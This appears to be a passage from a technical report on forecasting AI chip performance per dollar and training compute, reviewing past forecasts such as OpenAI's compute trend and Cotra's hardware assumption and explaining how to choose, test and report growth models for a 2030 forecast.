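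Pilz and colleagues avoided the problem by forecasting in 16-bit speed. They explain that a trend based on each system's fastest format would imply that formats keep shrinking, which they could not support. For company-owned systems, speed grew 2.7 times a year in 16-bit format and 3.0 times in the fastest format. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 1.7, nearly as much as the difference between the two rates for price-performance.

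### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. OpenAI attributed most of this growth to researchers paying for more chips and using them in parallel, and a smaller part to better chips. It thought the trend might last several more years but warned that no one could tell from past growth how long it would continue.

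By OpenAI's own figures, the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and the world's total hardware budget was about $1 trillion a year. If price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, spending had to grow by a factor of 8.7 a year to keep up with the trend. Starting from $5 million, it would have reached the entire $1 trillion budget in 5.6 years, around the beginning of 2024. If price-performance grew by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending would have reached that limit only four months later.

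The trend ended much sooner than that. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) found less than one doubling in the three years from 2018, compared with about ten in the three years before. Continuing the trend would have required a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, at an estimated cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

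Growth then resumed more slowly, with a doubling every 5.2 months since 2020 in Epoch AI's data. The 2021 post puts AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in OpenAI's chart, at roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Grok 4, released almost eight years later, used about 2,500 times as much compute, or 11 doublings. A doubling every 3.4 months would have given 27 doublings. AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time, which exaggerates the slowdown, but the projection would still have been too high by a factor of tens of thousands. No plausible error in the hardware growth rate would have nearly as large an effect. Over eight years, growth of 1.49 times a year gives a total only three times as high as growth of 1.3 times a year.

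### Cotra's hardware assumption

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report on when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect as large as the industrial revolution's. She assumed that computing per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. She describes this, in a passage quoted by Epoch AI, as slower than Moore's law but faster than the doubling every 3 to 4 years that she estimated for 2008 to 2018. Epoch AI's later estimate of 2.46 years for GPUs supports her figure, but it uses only chips released up to 2021, so it doesn't test her assumption for later years.

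Her model starts from 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 and sets a limit of 10^24. The limit is about 21 doublings away, which would take 53 years at her rate. A limit of this kind barely slows growth until performance is within a few doublings of it, so it had almost no effect on any date she gave before about 2070.

She also assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, which gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP, very close to the estimate for Grok 4. An Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares her inputs with later data and finds both hardware prices and spending fairly close, so the match does not seem to come from two errors cancelling out. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same results with less computing. She expected it to be much slower than it was.

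The hardware assumption affected Cotra's later dates more than her earlier ones. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that it is too optimistic to assume the price of computing will halve every 2.5 years for half a century. With slower hardware progress and one other adjustment, it arrives at later and more uncertain dates than hers.

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how large the delay from slower hardware progress could be. It ignores better algorithms and assumes that transformative AI needs a million times the compute of the largest run in 2025. Spending and compute per dollar both start out doubling every 2.5 years. If both trends continued, companies could afford the run in 2050, or in 2054 if compute per dollar doubled every 3.5 years instead. If spending stopped growing after a hundredfold increase, those dates would become 2058 and 2071, and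 the delay would grow from 4 years to 13.

### Exascale supercomputers

An exascale computer performs 10^18 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). On the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their 64-bit speed in solving a large set of equations, the first machine above 10^12 FLOP/s appeared in June 1997 and the first above 10^15 in June 2008. A forecaster who assumed that the next thousandfold gain would also take 11 years would have expected an exascale machine in 2019. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached that speed in 2022, so the doubling time had lengthened from about 1.1 to 1.4 years.

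A three-year delay is a modest error for a forecast made 11 years ahead, but the same forecast stated as a value for 2019 would have been too high by a factor of four or more. Measuring performance in 16-bit formats could also have hidden the miss, because in Pilz and colleagues' data Oak Ridge's previous machine, Summit, already had a 16-bit peak of 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019.

### A first check on the 2030 projection

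Pilz and colleagues projected 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026 and a million for June 2027. This was too low. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site, xAI's Colossus 2, had 1.5 million by November 2026. A small part of the shortfall arose because the projection applies only one year of growth to the 15 months between March 2025 and June 2026. Pilz and colleagues noted that the faster trend for company-owned systems would have given higher values.

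The projection seems to have been too low because owners bought more chips than expected, not because each chip was faster than expected. Capacity grew 7.5-fold in the 20 months after March 2025. At 1.6 times a year, speed per chip should have risen 2.2-fold in that time, and a Blackwell B200 is about 2.2 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit work. Even if Colossus 2 used only chips of that speed, it would need 3.4 times as many chips as Colossus, compared with the 2.2 times that the trend implied. Owners also found the electricity sooner than expected. The largest sites were approaching one gigawatt, which the projection did not reach until mid-2027.

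This pace may not last. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no one builds a bigger site first, the record would grow about 2.2 times a year from the end of 2026, below the 2.5 in the original trend. Sites on this scale take about two years to build, so plans for early 2028 are already a fairly good guide to what will exist then.

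### Supply and prices in 2026

Companies can spend more on hardware only if suppliers can deliver more of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Processor silicon was not the limit. This matters for the choice of model because Moore's law and most other hardware trends describe the silicon. Transistors can improve on schedule while a memory shortage limits the number of finished chips or raises their price.

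It isn't clear yet whether prices in 2026 still follow the trend. Epoch AI's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025 because its later sales estimates are incomplete. Even an updated series could miss a price rise, since Epoch AI gives every chip except the H100 and H200 a single price for its whole time on sale. The series also leaves out rental prices and the cost of servers and buildings.

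More expensive memory is the most obvious way for chip prices to rise, because memory makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. If memory became 50% more expensive, components would cost about a third more. If components account for a fifth of a chip's sale price, passing on the extra cost would raise that price by about 7%, or two months of progress at 49% a year. For a chip that its designer buys at close to component cost, as Google does with its TPUs, the increase could be nearly a third, or about nine months of progress. Either loss would happen only once. The doubling time would lengthen permanently only if memory kept getting more expensive relative to the rest of the chip.

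The product cycle could also make 2026 look like a break in the trend. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. At the end of 2025, average performance per dollar was 2.3 times that of an H100, almost exactly matching the GB300, Nvidia's best chip in the series. Growth of 49% would raise the average to 3.4 times by the end of 2026. Selling more GB300s at the current price can't raise it that far, so reaching 3.4 would require large sales of Rubin, a big shift towards custom chips such as Google's, or lower prices.

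## How to choose a growth model for a given forecast

A forecaster who needs a figure for 2030 has to choose a growth model before anyone knows whether 2026 stayed on the trend. It helps to start by deciding which quantity to forecast and to leave the choice of curve until late, because someone who starts with a favourite curve can usually find data that fit it.

### The quantity and the decision

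A company that will spend a fixed sum on chips in 2030 needs a forecast of the average performance per dollar of the chips on sale then, in the number format its software will use. An export regulator may need a forecast of the speed of the fastest single chip, and a data-centre operator with a fixed power supply needs a forecast of speed per watt. These measures have different doubling times, so a forecaster who specifies the decision first can rule out most published rates.

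The forecaster can treat speed per dollar as one series, or forecast speed and price separately and divide speed by price. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) recommends splitting a quantity when different causes drive its parts. It cites a test on twelve annual series, including airline accidents and computer sales. Splitting cut errors by 64% for the nine series whose parts were easier to forecast than the whole or varied less around their trends. For AI chips, splitting lets the forecaster include chips with unknown prices when estimating the speed trend. The price trend would still come from a few uncertain figures, so splitting is mainly worthwhile when prices are likely to change for reasons unrelated to speed, such as a memory shortage.

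Knowing which decision a forecast will inform can also bias the forecaster. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study of 62 large rail projects whose first-year demand forecasts were too high by a median of 96%, and they advise hiding a forecast's purpose from the forecaster. This is difficult for hardware forecasts because the purpose determines the number format and the kind of price. As a compromise, the user can define the quantity, and someone with nothing to gain from a high or low figure can choose the model.

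### The length of the record and its breaks

The next step is to compare the forecast horizon with the length of the record. Armstrong and colleagues advise using the longest series of valid and relevant data, because forecasters who can freely choose the starting date have a lot of control over the result. In one study they cite, the same kind of model predicted rising fertility when it used five years of data and falling fertility when it used thirty years.

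If the horizon is longer than the record, they suggest letting the trend fade and averaging it with trends from similar products. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, considers this too cautious. He forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem. Mergers or new rules often leave him with a relevant history shorter than the forecast period, but he still has strong reasons to expect growth throughout. His exception seems fair when such reasons exist, but caution is otherwise better because, in Farmer and Lafond's error formula, uncertainty about the average rate contributes more error than the yearly shocks once the horizon exceeds the record.

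The same two sources disagree about breaks in a trend. When recent and long-term trends point in different directions, Armstrong and colleagues would move the forecast back towards the long-term trend as the horizon lengthens. Gardner objects that every lasting change starts out looking like a short-term departure. A forecaster can't tell from the series alone whether a change will last, so following the recent trend requires a cause that will still operate at the horizon. The end of Dennard scaling was such a cause, but buyers switching from one Nvidia generation to the next is not, because it ends when they have switched.

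### Candidates and the evidence for each parameter

A short list of candidate models is enough. For hardware, it should include no change, a constant doubling time from a long record, and a growth rate fitted to the series being forecast. *Growth Models*, a textbook chapter, adds the logistic curve and the modified exponential, in which growth starts fast and slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling.

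The chapter's main example shows when a ceiling is justified. In it, several curves pass through two points: 9% of American households owned a television in 1950, and 85% did in 1959. For 1960, the simple exponential gives an impossible 109%, while the modified exponential gives 88%, close to the actual figure of about 87%. The approximate ceiling didn't have to be estimated from the sales data, because ownership can't exceed 100%.

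Performance per dollar has no such obvious limit. Every parameter beyond a level and a rate should therefore have support from outside the series.

| Extra parameter | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | a physical or economic limit only a few doublings away |
| Break | a dated cause that will last through the forecast |
| Acceleration | a new technology with known costs and a delivery date |
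| Effect of production | a reason to expect output growth to change, and a forecast of output |
| Size and date of the next step | announced specifications and release dates |
| Fading growth | a slowdown in the long record, or tests on similar series |

### Rolling hindcasts

The forecaster can then test the remaining candidates with a rolling hindcast, repeating the test from successive past dates as Farmer and Lafond did. The test forecasts should reach as far ahead as the real one, or as far as the data allow.

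Epoch AI's twelve quarterly values are enough for a small demonstration. One-year-ahead forecasts from each quarter between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024 give five errors per rule, and every forecast starts from the latest value available at the time. The last column shows each rule's average error on a logarithmic scale, divided by the average error of the no-change forecast.

| Rule | Typical error | Error relative to no change |
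|---|---|---|
| No change | factor of 1.8 | 1.00 |
| Rate fitted to the series so far | factor of 1.7 | 0.88 |
| The same rate, fading by a tenth each year | factor of 1.7 | 0.89 |
| Doubling every 2.46 years | factor of 1.4 | 0.53 |
| Doubling every 2 years | factor of 1.3 | 0.42 |
| Doubling every year | factor of 1.15 | 0.23 |

The fitted rates did badly because the series was nearly flat before mid-2024. The two slower fixed doubling times, which both predate the series, did better. The one-year doubling seems to score best, but that isn't evidence of forecasting skill, because only someone who had already seen the later data would have picked it. The five forecasts also overlap and cover only one change of chip generation. Most importantly, a three-year series is too short for even one five-year hindcast.

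### A penalised fit

When there is too little data to hold any back, forecasters often use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and charges for each parameter:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, including the size of the scatter, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model. For a least-squares fit to n points with independent, normally distributed errors, this becomes

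AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k + a constant

where RSS is the sum of squared distances from the curve. The model with the lower AIC should describe new data from the same process better. Only differences between models fitted to the same data matter, so the constant drops out. With twelve points, an extra parameter has to reduce RSS by at least 15% to pay for itself. For samples this small, statisticians usually add a further penalty of 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

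The same twelve values show how AIC can mislead. A line with a break in mid-2024 fits them far better than a straight line, and its AIC is lower by about 21, or 14 with the extra penalty. Differences above 10 normally count as strong evidence. But the fitted growth after the break is about 94% a year, which would give a 28-fold gain in five years. The series did bend, but AIC can't be used to identify the cause, which was the switch to Blackwell chips. The errors in this series also come in runs, which violates the assumption of independence. The forecaster should therefore ask for outside evidence before calculating AIC.

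*Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) reports that choosing a separate method for each series, by information criteria or expert rules, had not produced more accurate forecasts than using one good method for all of them.

### When no model wins

If several candidate models remain, averaging their forecasts is a sensible default. Armstrong and colleagues report that combining different extrapolation methods reduced errors by 4% to 24% in five studies, with an average of 16%. For hardware, it is better to average the logarithms of the forecast gains, which gives their geometric mean and keeps the highest forecast from dominating.

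Averaging forecasts is less useful when the models describe different futures. For example, Wright's law might give a low forecast if chip production levels off and a high one if it keeps growing. The average would describe neither case, so a planner would do better to see both forecasts, each with its condition.

### Simple and complex methods

Forecasting research generally favours simple methods. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 97 comparisons from 32 papers, and the simple method did about as well or better in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that measured the difference, errors from complex methods were on average 27% larger.

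This is weaker support for a two-parameter curve than it sounds. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people using the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has, so averaging eight models counts as simple. They also judged which method in each paper was simpler themselves, and they call these assessments crude. The review is still useful for hardware forecasts because 62 of the comparisons concern extrapolation, and simple methods matched or beat complex ones in 51 of those.

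The advantage of simple methods shrank over the M competitions, a series of forecasting contests on real data. According to Green and Armstrong, the simplest suitable methods had errors 34% smaller than the complex ones in the first contest and 27% smaller in the second, but only about 1% smaller in the third. They suspect that contestants had learned from the earlier results and stopped entering the complex methods that had failed.

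*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that the most accurate method was a complex hybrid of statistical and machine-learning techniques, which was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark, an average of simple methods. Only one of the six pure machine-learning entries beat a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. The two best methods also produced reliable 95% prediction intervals, so complex methods need not be overconfident.

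A hardware forecaster can combine forecasts from several methods more easily than copy M4's hybrid method. M4 had many more series than the earlier contests, and *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) describes how M5, its successor, added explanatory variables and groups of related retail sales. A dozen quarterly values for AI chips give a complex method much less data to learn from.

Simple models can lose on technology too. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, examined 327 papers in full and kept the 25 that met their criteria, which included a test on data withheld from the fit. In several of these, a plain exponential lost to a richer model:

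- For concrete skyscrapers, equations that linked a building's height to progress in concrete forecast better than an exponential or a logistic curve.
- Similar equations, linking passenger aircraft to their engines and fitted to data up to 1998, did better on later data.
- Sood and colleagues' model of steps and waits had smaller errors over the last five years of data on 25 technologies.

The richer models in these cases include a specific detail of how the technology advances, such as a component that limits the whole system. The same approach might work for an AI chip that has to wait for memory. The evidence is thin, though, because many of the 25 papers forecast patent counts or release dates instead of performance. Tsai and colleagues also conclude that no method is generally best.

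### Damped trends

A damped trend is a compromise between no change and constant growth. Growth continues but shrinks by a fixed factor φ each period. If b is the current yearly growth in ln P, the forecast for h years ahead is

ln P(h) = ln P0 + b × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

With φ = 1 this is ordinary exponential growth, and with φ = 0 there is no change. Any value in between leads to a ceiling, because the sum in brackets approaches φ/(1 − φ). At φ = 0.9 the limit is 9, so total future growth equals nine years of growth at the original rate. Gardner also interprets φ/(1 − φ) as the average length of a run when a trend continues steadily for a while and then changes at a random time.

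Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damping on 1,001 series from business, economics and demography. Averaged over all horizons, the percentage error fell from 18.1% with a linear trend to 16.2% with a damped one, mostly because of gains at longer horizons. But in a smaller sample broken down by type, most of the yearly series had strong trends. Their method damped only about a fifth of these and was about as accurate as it was without damping. A rival method that damped every trend produced forecasts well below the data when growth was strong.

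Hardware performance trends strongly, so the average result may not apply to it. In their 2009 study of 3,003 series from the third M competition, Gardner and McKenzie found that most fits included some damping. But when they estimated the initial trend from the whole fitting period, the most common choice for the yearly series was an undamped random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond use the same model for technology costs.

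Armstrong and colleagues exempt Moore's law from damping. They describe it as computer performance doubling about every two years for more than half a century, and they expect its causes to persist. Exempting a trend whose causes are expected to persist is reasonable, but the example is poor because Moore's law is about transistor counts rather than performance. Wang and colleagues found that growth in processor benchmark scores did slow, and a damped forecast would have correctly predicted a slowdown. An exemption needs evidence about the particular quantity being forecast, even when the trend is well known.

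The value of φ also needs a time unit. A φ of 0.9 a year is equivalent to about 0.974 a quarter, so applying 0.9 to quarterly data will forecast much less growth.

### A five-year forecast from the end of 2025

Suppose a company wants to know how much computing a fixed budget will buy at the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips sold at the end of 2025 averaged 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. This unit counts each operation once for every bit in the number format. As a check, the last column compares each answer with Google's TPU v6e, which had the highest performance per dollar (3.6 × 10^12) of the chips listed separately in the sales table.

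| Assumption | Five-year gain | Level at the end of 2030 | Relative to the TPU v6e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% a year | 7.3 times | 1.0 × 10^13 | 2.9 times |
| Doubling every 2.46 years | 4.1 times | 5.7 × 10^12 | 1.6 times |
| 49% a year, damped by 0.9 a year | 4.3 times | 6.1 × 10^12 | 1.7 times |
| Doubling every year | 32 times | 4.5 × 10^13 | 12 times |

The 49% rate measures the right thing, the average value that buyers got for their money. Its data cover a shorter period than the forecast and include only one complete change of generation, so the rate is defensible only with a wide range. The 90% interval for the rate alone gives gains of 4.7 to 12.6 times. The rate of about 40% estimated for 8-bit work would give a gain of 5.4 times.

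The 2.46-year doubling time comes from fifteen years of GPU releases, three times the length of the forecast, which reduces the risk of mistaking one product cycle for a trend. But the data end in 2021 and cover FP32 speed without tensor cores, so the doubling time may be too long for AI work.

Damping the 49% rate by a factor of 0.9 a year gives almost the same five-year gain as the 2.46-year doubling time, but this is partly luck. Nobody has estimated a damping factor for AI chips, and a factor of 0.8 would give a gain of 2.9 times, while 0.95 would give 5.5 times. A factor of 0.9 slows growth to about 27% in the fifth year, which is a reasonable hedge when the record is short, provided that the forecaster presents the factor as a judgement. Over ten years the two methods no longer agree. The damped trend gives a gain of 10 times and the 2.46-year doubling time gives 17, while steady growth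 of 49% gives 54.

A forecast that performance per dollar will double every year is hard to defend. Nvidia's GB200 offered about 1.9 times the performance per dollar of the H100 when it went on sale at the end of 2024. To sustain the one-year rate, buyers would have to make a switch of roughly that size every year until 2030. This isn't impossible, but the forecast would need support from a product plan, not just from the rise after mid-2024.

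The geometric mean of the three defensible gains is 5.1 times, or a doubling every 2.1 years. This mean gives the recent rate some extra weight, because two of the three forecasts start from 49%. Including the one-year doubling would raise the mean to 8 times, so averaging offers little protection against a bad forecast.

### What to report

Armstrong and colleagues argue for full disclosure of data and methods, partly because it lets others find mistakes. They also cite a study of election polls in which fuller reporting of methods was associated with greater accuracy (correlation 0.51). For a hardware forecast, nine entries are enough to let a reader repeat the calculation, and here they are filled in for the example above.

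| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | average peak performance per dollar of AI chips sold in a quarter |
| Number format | bit-operations per second, so speed multiplied by bits per number |
| Price basis | purchase price of the chip or module without the server, in 2025 dollars; procurement cost for Google and Amazon |
| Sample | 24 chips weighted by spending, with a long-run rate from 470 GPUs |
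| Dates | 2023 to 2025 for the chips, 2006 to 2021 for the GPUs |
| Starting level | 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025 |
| Doubling time | 2.1 years, the average of three models with gains of 4.1, 4.3 and 7.3 times |
| 95% prediction interval | gain of 0.9 to 27 times by the end of 2030 |
| Observation that would change the model | a level below 1.1 × 10^12 or above 6.6 × 10^12 at the end of 2027 |

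The interval uses the random walk with the noise and autocorrelation assumed earlier for GPUs. It is wide enough to include a small fall in performance per dollar, which could happen if chip prices rose sharply.

The thresholds in the last row come from the same random walk, projected two years ahead. A 2027 figure between them would be weak evidence about which of the slower models is right, because forecasts based on steady growth of 49% a year and on a 2.46-year doubling time would differ by only 26% by then. The product cycle could also distort the figure, so the fairest comparison is with a quarter in which a later generation has as large a share of spending as Blackwell had at the end of 2025. If performance per dollar is still close to 1.4 × 10^12 then, the forecaster should lengthen the doubling time even though that value is within the thresholds.
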